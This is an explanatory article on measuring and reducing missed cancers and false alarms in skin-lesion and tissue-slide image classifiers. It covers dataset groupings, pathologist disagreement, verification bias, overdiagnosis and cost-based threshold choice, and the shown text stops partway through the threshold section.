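# Malignant-versus-benign errors in skin-lesion and tissue-slide image classifiers: how to measure, price and reduce them

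## How the classifiers work and what each kind of mistake does to a patient

An image classifier for cancer diagnosis is a computer program that takes a picture of a mark on the skin, or of a thin slice of tissue on a microscope slide, and returns a diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on thousands of pictures whose diagnoses doctors already know. The mistakes that matter are those that confuse benign with malignant, whereas mistaking one kind of harmless mole for another doesn't change anyone's treatment. A *missed cancer*, or false negative, is a malignant lesion or slide that the classifier labels benign, and it can leave a tumour growing untreated. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a benign lesion or slide that the classifier labels malignant, and it can put a healthy person through worry, a biopsy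 or an operation.

### From skin and tissue to a picture

A clinic that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs needs several of each lesion. NHS England's guide for such services, *A teledermatology roadmap*, suggests a picture showing where the lesion is on the body, plus close-ups with and without a measuring scale. For urgent suspected cancer, it also requires a dermoscopic picture. Dermoscopy means viewing the skin through an illuminated magnifier that reduces surface glare, making colours and structures in the upper layers visible. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists the features clinicians look for: a network of pigment, dots and globules, streaks, vessels, and white or blue-grey areas. No single feature is enough to diagnose every case. Some melanomas are small, lack the typical structures or look like ordinary moles, and these are the most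 likely to lead to false reassurance.

A tissue slide takes more work. A doctor removes a piece of tissue, and the laboratory soaks it in formaldehyde to stop it decaying, sets it in paraffin wax and cuts it into slices 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. The slices are nearly transparent, so technicians stain them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the whole slide at high magnification to produce a *whole-slide image*. A large one has more than 100,000 by 100,000 pixels and takes up over 10 gigabytes, according to *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026).

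Most networks take images far smaller than a slide scan. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026), for instance, shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training. Shrinking an entire slide that far would make its cells too small to see, so software cuts the scan into small tiles, or *patches*, and the network analyses those. *Predicting MammaPrint Recurrence Risk from Breast Cancer Pathological Images* cuts each slide into thousands to hundreds of thousands of patches, each 256 by 256 pixels.

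A small tumour may fill only a few of a slide's patches. The error rate per patch also differs from the error rate per slide. Suppose a network raises a false alarm on one benign patch in a thousand. It would then flag about ten patches on a wholly benign slide of 10,000, and a rule that flags any slide with a flagged patch would flag almost every slide.

### From a picture to a diagnosis

For each picture, the network produces one score per possible diagnosis, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then reports the diagnosis with the highest probability. ISIC 2018, a widely used collection of dermoscopic pictures, has seven possible diagnoses. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates group melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch whose classification as a cancer is open to dispute) as malignant, and moles, benign keratoses,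 dermatofibromas and vascular lesions as benign. Each of these two groups is called a *superclass*.

Choosing the diagnosis with the highest probability can itself cause a missed cancer. Suppose the network assigns 40% to a mole, 30% to melanoma, 20% to basal cell carcinoma and 10% to actinic keratosis. The program reports a mole, although the three diagnoses on the malignant side total 60%. A program that added those three probabilities and compared the sum with a threshold would flag the lesion at any threshold below 60%.

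Training needs a number for how wrong each answer is, and the usual one is *cross-entropy*. For a picture whose true diagnosis is y, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

where p_y is the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. Training adjusts the network so as to lower the average loss over all the pictures.

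Suppose a lesion is a melanoma and the network gives that diagnosis a probability of 0.2. If the other 0.8 went to basal cell carcinoma, the patient would still see a specialist. If it went to a harmless mole, the patient might go home. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, in both cases, because it depends only on the probability given to the correct diagnosis. The loss is also 1.61 for a mole given 0.2 on "mole" and 0.8 on "melanoma". The correction that follows lowers the score of each wrong diagnosis in proportion to the probability it received, whichever diagnosis it is.

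Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates object that cross-entropy treats confusing two benign lesions as no less serious than a potentially fatal miss. They are right about the formula, but cross-entropy also favours accurate probabilities, and a hospital that has them can account for the harm of each kind of mistake later, when it sets the threshold. The equal treatment becomes a problem when the probabilities are inaccurate or the program reports only the most likely diagnosis.

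### A thousand urgent referrals

British family doctors refer patients with a suspicious lesion to hospital on an urgent pathway. Only 6% of these referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to NICE, which advises the English health service on tests and treatments. NHS England's *Urgent suspected cancer referrals* calls this share the conversion rate. In classifier evaluation, it is the *prevalence*, the share of tested cases that are cancer.

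1,000 referrals contain about 60 cancers and 940 other lesions. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of the cancers and clears 42% of the other lesions. The maker of DERM, a system already used in British hospitals, assumed the 42% figure in its economic model, based on real-world data.

| | Cancer | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 57 | 545 (false alarms) | 602 |
| Classifier clears | 3 (missed cancers) | 395 | 398 |
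| All | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that the classifier flags, 57 of 60, or 95%. The *critical error rate* is the share of cancers it misses, 3 of 60, or 5%. *Specificity* is the share of benign cases that it clears, 395 of 940. These rates come from the table's columns, which group cases by true diagnosis. Patients and their doctors start with the classifier's answer, so they need rates from the rows. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are cancers, 57 of 602, or 9.5%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared cases that are benign, 395 of 398, or 99.2%.

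That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds. A program that cleared every patient without examining any images would have a negative predictive value of 94%, even though it would miss all 60 cancers. It would also be right 94% of the time, compared with only 45% for the classifier in the table.

Predictive values also change with prevalence. In *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026) consider an imaging method with 92.9% sensitivity and 43.6% specificity, used in a group where 200 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas. It misses 14 melanomas and raises 451 false alarms. A cleared patient has almost a 4% chance of having melanoma. Among referrals with a melanoma prevalence of 6%, that chance would be about 1%. Yet only 8 of the 37 systematic reviews that Sollis and colleagues examined reported negative predictive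 values.

The 60 needs a footnote of its own. The urgent pathway, as NICE's *Quality statement 2* (2016) defines it, is for suspected melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and rare skin cancers, and O'Neill, Sharma and Shahidullah (2024), in *Do suspected cancer pathway referrals to dermatology meet the NICE criteria*, describe the 6% as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. Basal cell carcinomas, the commonest skin cancers, therefore sit among the 940. In this arithmetic a flag on one of them counts as a false alarm, although the patient does have a cancer. (The NHS England roadmap puts the share of melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma nearer 8%.)

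### When the classifier misses a skin cancer

The three missed cancers in the table carry equal weight there. For the patients, a great deal depends on which cancer it was.

Melanoma grows from the pigment cells of the skin and is the skin cancer most likely to kill. *Statistics at a Glance*, from SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's cancer registry programme, gives five-year relative survival, which leaves out deaths from other causes. For 2016 to 2022, it was 100% for melanoma confined to its original site, 76% after spread to nearby lymph nodes and 34% after distant spread. English figures look similar for the earlier stages. Cancer Research UK's *Survival for melanoma skin cancer* reports around 100% at stage 1, 85% at stage 2 and almost 75% at stage 3 for diagnoses between 2013 and 2017. It gives no five-year figure for stage 4 because the official statistics predate the newer immunotherapies.

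The drop in survival from 100% to 34% applies only to patients whose tumour spreads between the wrong answer and the next examination. Some missed melanomas are still confined to the skin when the patient comes back, and the delay may then mean no more than a wider excision. Others had already spread when the clinic took the photograph. Survival figures by stage do not show how many tumours spread during the delay.

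A second photograph helps less when it isn't compared with the first. Pham and colleagues describe a study of 206 melanomas in which only 41% of those found during monitoring were recognisable from a single follow-up picture. Readers recognised the rest only by comparing the new picture with the old one, so a classifier that assesses one picture at a time could well miss the same melanoma twice.

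Squamous cell carcinoma is usually curable, but 1.5 to 5% of cases spread, according to Palmqvist and von Beckerath (2026) in *Poor Outcome of Metastatic Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma*. Among 137 Stockholm patients whose cancer had spread, the median time from first diagnosis to regional spread was 7 months, and 56% were alive after two years. The median age was 81, so some of the deaths will have had other causes. These patients' original tumours had been diagnosed, so the figures can't show how much faster the disease progresses when the tumour goes unnoticed. For the disease as a whole, *Advanced Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma* cites a large American study in which 2.1% of patients died of it.

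Basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads, according to Cancer Research UK's *Managing suspected skin cancer in primary care*. If left untreated, though, it can destroy the tissue around it. This matters because over 80% of basal and squamous cell carcinomas grow on the head and neck, according to the British guideline *Non-melanoma skin cancer*. A few months' delay will usually mean a somewhat larger operation, perhaps beside an eye or on the nose. Deaths are rare and result from neglected tumours.

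### When the mistake is on a slide

A prostate biopsy consists of thin cores of tissue, and a tumour may show up as a small cluster of abnormal glands in one of them. If a classifier clears that slide and no pathologist looks at it, the man gets a benign report and returns to routine checks. The harm depends on the tumour's Gleason grade, a measure of how disordered the glands look. Many men with only grade 3, the mildest that pathologists now normally report, would have gone on to monitoring anyway. A man with grade 4 or 5 may lose the time in which treatment could have cured him. In the breast, a missed cancer delays surgery and drug treatment, but the lump or shadow that prompted the biopsy is still there, and a radiologist who thinks a benign report doesn't explain it can ask for another biopsy.

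Mistakes on slides can be more serious than mistakes on photographs because slides come later in diagnosis. A suspicious photograph leads to a biopsy, which produces a slide, so a pathologist can correct a false alarm before any cancer treatment begins. No similar test normally follows the slide, and Dammak and colleagues point out that final treatment decisions usually depend on the biopsy result. The difference is smaller for missed cancers, because a photograph wrongly classified as benign leads to no biopsy and no pathologist can catch the mistake. The skin lesion does remain visible, though, unlike a tumour in the prostate.

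Pathologists can guard against mistakes by ordering another stain, having a new section cut from the wax block or asking a colleague. A classifier usually has only the scan. Sollis and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 92% for programs that diagnose melanoma from slides. Such a program may be useful as a second opinion, but if it made the final decision before treatment, one in ten patients with melanoma would be sent home untreated.

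### What a false alarm costs

A suspected melanoma usually leads to an excision, a small operation under local anaesthetic, followed by a scar and an anxious wait for the pathologist's report. Doctors working without classifiers also remove many benign lesions. In one randomised trial reviewed by Pham and colleagues, doctors removed 3.7 benign lesions for every malignant one, and adding a second imaging method reduced the ratio to 1.8.

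A false alarm does modest harm to each patient, but it can happen to many patients. NICE counts 1.2 million dermatology referrals a year in the UK, about 60% of them urgent. If a classifier assessed all 720,000 urgent referrals, each percentage point of specificity would change the result for about 6,800 people without cancer, and each point of sensitivity would change it for about 430 people with cancer. False alarms also delay care for everyone else in the queue, including people with psoriasis and other painful conditions that need a specialist.

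If someone doubts a false alarm on a tissue slide, it may end with an extra stain or a repeat biopsy. Otherwise, the patient is treated for a cancer they don't have. For example, removing the prostate can leave a man incontinent or impotent. The pathologist who examines the prostate afterwards may well find no tumour, but too late to spare the patient the surgery.

### Three ways to use the answer

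How much of this harm reaches a patient depends on how the hospital uses the classifier's output. The mildest use is as advice to a clinician, who also examines the lesion or slide and makes the decision. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* describes a workflow in which the pathologist reads every scan and the software's analysis is optional. If the classifier misses a cancer, that mistake then does harm only if the clinician misses the cancer too. This safeguard is limited because melanomas that a program misclassifies as benign often look harmless to people too, and because a confident "benign" on the screen can sway the clinician.

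A hospital can also use the classifier to sort its queue. A clinician still sees every case but sees the flagged ones first, so a patient whose cancer the classifier misses waits longer. The urgent pathway aims to confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days, whereas DERM's maker told NICE that patients on routine pathways may wait up to 12 months to see a dermatologist.

In the third use, the classifier decides alone, and a patient whose lesion it clears goes home without a clinician looking at the picture. The assessors who advised NICE estimated that a professional's review could raise a sensitivity of 95% to around 98%. Of the 60 cancers in the table, about one would then be missed instead of three. Without the review, those three patients depend largely on noticing changes themselves. Cancer Research UK advises family doctors to ask anyone who needs no further investigation to get back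 in touch if the lesion changes in size, shape or colour.

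## Deciding which mistakes count as dangerous

A rate of missed cancers, such as three out of 60, can't be interpreted without a list of the diagnoses that count as cancer. Changing whether a single diagnosis counts can more than double the rate, even if the classifier stays the same. The rate also depends on whose diagnosis is treated as correct, which is usually that of one pathologist's report.

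### How three public datasets draw the line

The skin grouping for ISIC 2018 has counterparts for tissue slides. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates divide three public collections like this:

| Dataset | Pictures | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 | Skin lesions under dermoscopy | Mole, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma, vascular lesion | Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis |
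| SICAPv2 | Patches of prostate biopsy slides | Non-cancerous tissue | Gleason grades 3, 4 and 5 |
| BreaKHis | Breast tumours under the microscope | Adenosis, fibroadenoma, phyllodes tumour, tubular adenoma | Ductal, lobular, mucinous and papillary carcinoma |

Other papers, such as *Explainable AI-Based Skin Cancer Detection*, split the skin diagnoses the same way. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) keep the skin and prostate groupings and describe mix-ups within a group as minor disagreements.

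Some of those mix-ups are not minor. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) describe the 10,015 training images of ISIC 2018 in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*. Of these, 1,954 fall on the malignant side: 1,113 melanomas, 514 basal cell carcinomas and 327 in the actinic keratosis class. The last class also includes Bowen's disease, a squamous cell carcinoma that hasn't yet grown below the skin's outermost layer. Doctors can treat Bowen's disease and the precancerous keratoses locally, without surgery.

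Labeling a melanoma as actinic keratosis doesn't change the critical error rate, because both classes are grouped as malignant. But the patient may then get only a cream or a few seconds of freezing, which leaves the melanoma in the skin and sends no tissue to a pathologist who could catch the mistake. This confusion is realistic because lentigo maligna, an early melanoma of sun-damaged skin, can look much like a pigmented actinic keratosis on the face. Tschandl and colleagues cite a paper whose title calls the distinction a "diagnostic challenge".

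A classifier that labelled all 1,113 melanomas as actinic keratosis would have a critical error rate of zero. By this measure, it would look better than a classifier that recognised every melanoma but labelled 111 actinic keratoses as benign, which would have a rate of 5.7%.

The seven classes also leave out invasive squamous cell carcinoma, one of the cancers that the British urgent pathway is meant to find. A classifier trained only on these pictures therefore cannot label a lesion as this cancer.

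The prostate grouping has a similar problem with severity. Silva-Rodríguez (2020), in *SICAPv2*, published slides with an overall score for each slide and a grade for each patch. The test portion has 393 patches of grade 3, 853 of grade 4 and 232 of grade 5, according to Silva-Rodríguez, Colomer and colleagues (2021) in *Self-learning for weakly supervised Gleason grading of local patterns*. A classifier that missed every grade 5 patch and nothing else would have a critical error rate of 15.7%, while one that missed every grade 3 patch and nothing else would have a rate of 26.6%. By this measure, missing all the most aggressive tissue counts as a less serious error than missing all the mildest, only because there is less of it.

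BreaKHis looks easier to divide, since its eight types fall fairly naturally into benign and malignant groups. Confusing two benign types can still matter, because surgeons normally remove a phyllodes tumour, which can grow back and is sometimes malignant, but often leave a fibroadenoma alone. The larger difficulty is that the dataset has no separate class for atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer) or for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Breast pathologists disagree most on these diagnoses.

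### Two groups, three groups or every pair

Another approach is to sort diagnoses by what the clinic does next. For ISIC 2018, this could give three groups: melanoma, which needs urgent excision; basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, which need treatment that can usually wait; and the four benign diagnoses, which need no treatment.

| True diagnosis → classifier's answer | Two groups | Three groups |
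|---|---|---|
| Melanoma → mole | Missed cancer | Urgent case sent home |
| Melanoma → actinic keratosis | No dangerous error | Urgent case made to wait |
| Actinic keratosis → benign keratosis | Missed cancer | Non-urgent case sent home |
| Basal cell carcinoma → melanoma | No dangerous error | Non-urgent case rushed |
| Mole → actinic keratosis | False alarm | Unneeded minor treatment |

With three groups, there are six kinds of dangerous or wasteful mistake instead of two. A full table of diagnosis pairs is more detailed, because seven diagnoses make 42 possible mistakes and each could have its own penalty. Mistaking a melanoma for a mole could then have a larger penalty than mistaking a basal cell carcinoma for one, a ranking everybody in the field would accept.

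A table with a separate penalty for every pair of classes is hard to fill in. Hardly anyone has evidence on the relative harm of calling a dermatofibroma a vascular lesion, and there are few images to test on. HAM10000 has 115 pictures of dermatofibromas, so a 15% test sample would contain about 17, and any errors among them would be split across six wrong classes. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates build such a table, but they use only three different values and concede that such a rigid scheme "may oversimplify the risk continuum" where experts disagree.

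Three groups seem the better basis for a headline figure. The full table is still worth publishing as unweighted counts, so that a hospital that treats actinic keratosis differently can regroup the results.

### How far pathologists agree

Every grouping assumes that the true diagnosis is known. *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption for skin lesions that look like moles or melanomas, with 187 pathologists from 10 American states. The researchers split 240 biopsies into five sets of 48. Each pathologist read one set on glass slides, one per case, so 36 to 39 pathologists judged each slide. Three experienced skin pathologists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for each case.

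The pathologists used an average of 10 different terms for the same slide. The researchers therefore grouped the answers into five classes by treatment, much like the three groups above. A class I lesion, such as an ordinary mole, needs nothing more. Class II includes moderately abnormal moles, and class III includes severely abnormal ones and melanoma in situ, which hasn't grown below the outermost layer of skin. Class IV is thin invasive melanoma, and class V is thicker invasive melanoma.

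Agreement with the reference was 92% for class I and 72% for class V, but only 25%, 40% and 43% for classes II, III and IV. When 118 pathologists reread the same glass slides at least eight months later, they chose the same class as before only 67% of the time.

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240. Their 6,900 readings matched the reference panel's diagnosis 75.3% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue without atypia, 84% for DCIS and only 48% for atypia.

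Both teams printed their full tables of counts, so it's possible to score the pathologists as if they were classifiers and then move the line:

| What counts as a miss | Missed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: invasive melanoma read as class I or II | 481 of 4,452 | 10.8% |
| Skin: class III, IV or V read as class I or II | 1,696 of 6,699 | 25.3% |
| Skin: invasive melanoma read as class III or lower | 1,359 of 4,452 | 30.5% |
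| Breast: invasive cancer read as anything milder | 26 of 663 | 3.9% |
| Breast: invasive cancer or DCIS read as atypia or benign | 282 of 2,760 | 10.2% |

The three skin rates come from the same people reading the same slides. Readers diagnosed 23 of the 26 misread invasive breast cancers as ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which would normally still lead to treatment.

These rates overstate everyday error because both teams purposely included many difficult cases, and the pathologists couldn't order another stain or ask a colleague. For an ordinary mix of skin biopsies, about 83% of which are class I, Elmore and colleagues estimate that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses. They estimate that the panel would move 16% of patients diagnosed with invasive melanoma down to class I or II, but only 0.5% of class I and II patients up to invasive melanoma.

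A newer study by Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, comes closer to ordinary practice. It covers 792 lesions that doctors at eight German hospitals had removed on suspicion of melanoma. Eight experts read digital scans of every lesion. They were unanimous on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 melanomas in situ. For 72 lesions no diagnosis won five votes, and the most experienced member decided alone. He settled 34 of the 103 thinnest invasive melanomas this way, so about a third of the reference diagnoses in that group rest on one man's opinion.

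Pathologists' grades for prostate patches are no more reliable. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.65 between pathologists, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Scoring a classifier against one pathologist

In the German study, the panel disagreed with the local pathologist on 118 of the 792 lesions, or 14.9%. Many of those disagreements wouldn't affect a two-group score. In 33 cases, the panel only changed whether a melanoma was called invasive or in situ. But it also changed 23 local diagnoses from melanoma to mole, and 15 from mole to melanoma.

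Imagine a classifier that gave the panel's answer for every lesion. Scored against the local reports, it would appear to have missed 23 of roughly 300 melanomas, about 8%, by calling them moles. It would also have 15 false alarms on moles that the panel considered melanomas. (The panel moved another 18 local melanomas to "other" diagnoses, some of which may be different cancers.)

The size of the distortion depends on how common cancer is. Take 1,000 biopsied lesions, 200 of them melanomas, and a pathologist who recognises 95% of the melanomas and 98% of the moles. The pathologist labels 190 real melanomas and 16 moles as melanoma, 206 in all. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 80%, making its mistakes independently of the pathologist, would flag about 180 of the 190 and 3 of the 16. Its measured sensitivity would be

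$$\frac{0.95 \times 190 + 0.20 \times 16}{206} \approx 89\%$$

More than half of its apparent misses would be moles that it had rightly cleared.

Assuming independent errors favors the pathologist over the classifier. If developers train a classifier on one pathologist's reports, it may learn that person's habits. A classifier that perfectly imitated the pathologist in this example would score 100% and still miss one melanoma in 20. A score against a single reader can therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

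Having more than one pathologist read each case helps make the labels more reliable. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists reviewed 121 difficult tumours and changed five diagnoses from mole to melanoma. They disagreed with only 5.7% of local diagnoses at one of the German hospitals, compared with 17% to 19% at the others with enough cases to compare. That hospital requires a second reader for every melanoma diagnosis and routinely uses extra stains on abnormal moles and melanomas. Differences in its patients may also have contributed to the lower rate, but both practices are easy to copy when building a test set.

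An expert panel's classifications are still opinions. Elmore and colleagues point out that there was no evidence that their breast experts' classifications predicted patients' outcomes any better than the participants' did.

### Cancers that would never have done harm

Even a perfect pathologist would leave one problem untouched. Some tumours meet every microscopic criterion for cancer and would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime. Finding them is *overdiagnosis*. It differs from a false alarm because the diagnosis is correct, yet the patient gets the scar, the worry and the years of check-ups with nothing in return. (The word has a looser use as well: Haggenmüller and colleagues apply it to biopsies that turned out not to be melanoma.)

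Doctors remove the tumour and never learn what it would have done, so no one can identify which patients were overdiagnosed, and the evidence has to come from whole populations. If doctors biopsy more skin and find more early melanomas, while deaths hardly change, then many of the extra melanomas were probably harmless. American melanoma diagnoses have risen much faster than deaths for decades. Better treatment could explain part of the gap, so the share of melanomas that are overdiagnosed remains in dispute.

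A classifier gets full credit on a test set for detecting each of these tumours. If a new version finds 20 more melanomas than the old one and all 20 are in situ, its sensitivity goes up, but the number of patients who benefited is unknown. Reporting sensitivity separately for in situ, thin and thick melanomas at least shows which group the gain came from.

The argument is sharpest over prostate tumours. Pathologists add the two main grades in a biopsy to get a Gleason score, and the lowest score they normally give is 3+3=6. Tumours that consist only of grade 3 tissue almost never spread, and many older men die with one they never knew about. Some doctors therefore want to stop calling these tumours cancer. They argue that the word frightens men into surgery or radiotherapy they don't need, and that monitoring could continue under another name.

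Their opponents reply that the tissue invades its surroundings, as cancers do, and that a man told he has no cancer may stop coming for checks. They add that a biopsy samples only a small part of the prostate, so a score of 6 in the cores doesn't rule out grade 4 a few millimetres away. This last objection seems the strongest, because it would hold even if everyone agreed that pure grade 3 disease is harmless.

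Breast specialists have a similar debate about whether low-risk DCIS should still be called cancer. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* reports that in one review of 12 studies, kappa for different aspects of DCIS grading ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, with most values below 0.60. Renaming only the low-risk cases is risky if pathologists can't reliably identify them.

Whether slides with a score of 6 are called cancer affects a classifier's critical error rate, by an amount that depends on the dataset. In SICAPv2, 14 of the 119 slides with cancer have a score of 6. In PANDA, a much larger prostate collection, 2,666 of 7,724 do. If a classifier missed half the slides with a score of 6 and made no other errors, its critical error rate would be 5.9% on SICAPv2 and 17.3% on PANDA. If those slides no longer counted as cancer, both rates would drop to zero, and the half that the classifier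 flagged would become false alarms.

The exemption can't apply to single patches either, because a grade 3 patch may come from a man whose Gleason score is 3+5=8 and who needs treatment.

### Lesions that nobody biopsied

Doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them, so the labels on harmless-looking lesions rest on opinion rather than a pathologist's examination. The resulting error in a classifier's score is called *verification bias*.

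In HAM10000, pathology confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of the pictures. For benign diagnoses only, Tschandl and colleagues also accepted three other kinds of proof: a mole that hadn't changed over three visits or a year and a half, a scan with a microscope that images living skin, or the same unequivocal verdict from two of the team. So about 58% of the benign pictures have no pathology report. The share with a report varies widely by source. All 2,259 pictures from an Australian practice have one, compared with 1.2% of the 3,954 from a Viennese programme that monitors people with many moles.

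Most of those Viennese labels are surely right, since a mole that stays the same for 18 months is rarely a melanoma. The few wrong ones are dangerous because a melanoma that looks harmless to doctors goes into the dataset as a mole, and a classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

In a hypothetical example, 60 of 1,000 lesions are cancers. Doctors biopsy 50 of the cancers and 250 of the 940 benign lesions. The classifier flags 48 of the 50 biopsied cancers but only 4 of the 10 the doctors missed. It also flags 150 of the 250 biopsied benign lesions and 138 of the other 690.

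| How the test treats lesions without a biopsy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 96% | 40% |
| Counts them all as benign | 96% | 69% |
| Knows the truth about every lesion | 87% | 69% |

Counting unbiopsied lesions as benign gives almost exactly the right specificity but hides six of the eight cancers the classifier missed. Leaving those lesions out hides the same six and makes its false-alarm rate look far too high. The German dataset leaves them out, since every lesion in it has a pathology report because doctors had already found it suspicious.

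Tschandl and colleagues also dropped lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, for example when the pathologist favoured a mole but couldn't rule out an early melanoma. That makes sense for teaching a classifier from clear examples, but dropping these lesions from a test set removes some of the patients for whom a second opinion would be most useful.

Nobody can ethically cut out thousands of harmless-looking moles to check them, so the practical alternative is to follow patients and see who is later diagnosed with cancer. *Undetected cancer in clinical prostate biopsies*, a Swedish dataset, does this for slides from 213 men whose biopsies pathologists had read as benign. Doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in 88 of them within 30 months, and the other 125 remained free of it for eight years. Because the researchers selected the men by outcome, 88 in 213 isn't a miss rate. A later cancer also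 doesn't prove that the first slides contained one, because the needle may have missed it. Following discharged skin patients raises similar difficulties.

### What to write down before scoring

A developer who picks the grouping after seeing the results can pick the one that flatters. A clinic can prevent this by fixing its choices on a single page beforehand. For a skin classifier, the page might read:

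- Melanoma, including melanoma in situ, and invasive squamous cell carcinoma are urgent. Basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease need treatment that can wait. A melanoma that the classifier puts in any group but the urgent one is a missed cancer.
- Each lesion counts once, however many pictures it has. (For prostate slides, each man counts once.)
- Three pathologists read every biopsy without seeing the classifier's answer or one another's, and the majority decides. Lesions without a majority stay in the test, with their results on a separate line.
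- A lesion without a biopsy counts as benign only if a new picture after an agreed interval, say 18 months, shows no change. The clinic reports how many lesions have neither, and how the sensitivity would change if 1% of them were cancers.
- The published results include the full table of diagnoses against answers, and sensitivity for in situ, thin and thick melanomas separately.

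## Putting a price on each mistake and setting the threshold

After defining what counts as a missed cancer, a clinic has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed cancer. That number is the *cost ratio*, and it determines the *threshold*, the predicted probability of cancer above which the classifier flags a case. A ratio of 20 gives a threshold of about 4.8%, and a ratio of 100 gives about 1%.

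### From costs to a threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold from a *cost matrix*, a table with one cost for each combination of answer and truth. A skin clinic's matrix might look like this, in invented units where a needless appointment costs 1:

| | Lesion is benign | Lesion is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 1 | 10 |
| Classifier clears | 0 | 30 |

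A cancer that the classifier flags has a cost of 10, because the patient needs an operation and may still die of the disease. A cancer that it calls benign has a cost of 30, because treatment starts later. The classifier's answer affects only the difference, so the cost of a missed cancer, C_MC, is 30 − 10 = 20. A benign case has a cost of 1 if flagged and 0 if not, so the cost of a false alarm, C_FA, is 1 − 0 = 1.

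Now take a lesion whose probability of being cancer is p. Compared with clearing it, flagging it saves C_MC if it is cancer and wastes C_FA if it is benign. On average, flagging pays when

$$p\,C_{MC} > (1-p)\,C_{FA}$$

Collecting the terms in p on the left gives the rule: flag when

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{MC}} = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

where R is the cost ratio, C_MC divided by C_FA. With R = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. A clinic that forgot to subtract the 10 would use a ratio of 30 and a threshold of 3.2%.

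The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two mistakes, so the clinic can measure them in pounds or in days of healthy life and get the same result. A program that flags a lesion only when cancer is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%, which would be right if a missed cancer were no worse than a needless appointment.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In his example, the published cost matrix for a set of German loan applications assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same either way. A clinic could make a similar mistake by counting the chance of early treatment twice, as a loss of 20 when the classifier misses a cancer and as a gain of 20 when it finds one. The difference between the two outcomes would then be 40, which would lower the threshold to 2.4%.

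With more than two groups, the clinic works out the expected cost of each action and takes the cheapest. Here is an invented matrix for three groups:

| | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent appointment | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Routine appointment | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sent home | 60 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the classifier gives a lesion a 2% probability of being melanoma, 10% of being in the middle group and 88% of being benign. An urgent appointment has an expected cost of 0.93, a routine one 0.84 and sending the patient home 1.70, so the patient gets a routine appointment. If the probability of melanoma were 4% and that of a benign lesion 86%, the expected costs would be 0.91, 1.23 and 2.90, and the patient would get an urgent appointment.

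### Choosing between two settings

Return to the 1,000 urgent referrals with 60 cancers. Setting A is the one from the earlier example, with 95% sensitivity and 42% specificity. Setting B is an invented alternative with a higher threshold, 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The total cost, in false alarms, depends on the ratio:

| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Cost at ratio 20 | Cost at ratio 100 | Cost at ratio 200 |
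|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 3 | 545 | 605 | 845 | 1,145 |
| Setting B | 6 | 282 | 402 | 882 | 1,482 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | 940 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| Refer no one | 60 | 0 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 12,000 |

Setting A finds three more cancers than B but raises 263 more false alarms, so it is better than B only if one missed cancer counts as more than about 88 false alarms. Referring everyone finds the three cancers A misses but raises 395 more false alarms, so it is better than A only if that ratio is above about 132. A is therefore the best choice only at ratios from about 88 to 132. B is the best of the four at any ratio from about 5 to 88.

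The relevant group is the 266 people whom A flags and B clears, and only three of them (1.1%) have cancer. A hospital could easily overlook this, because 9.5% of all the people A flags have cancer, which looks like a good yield.

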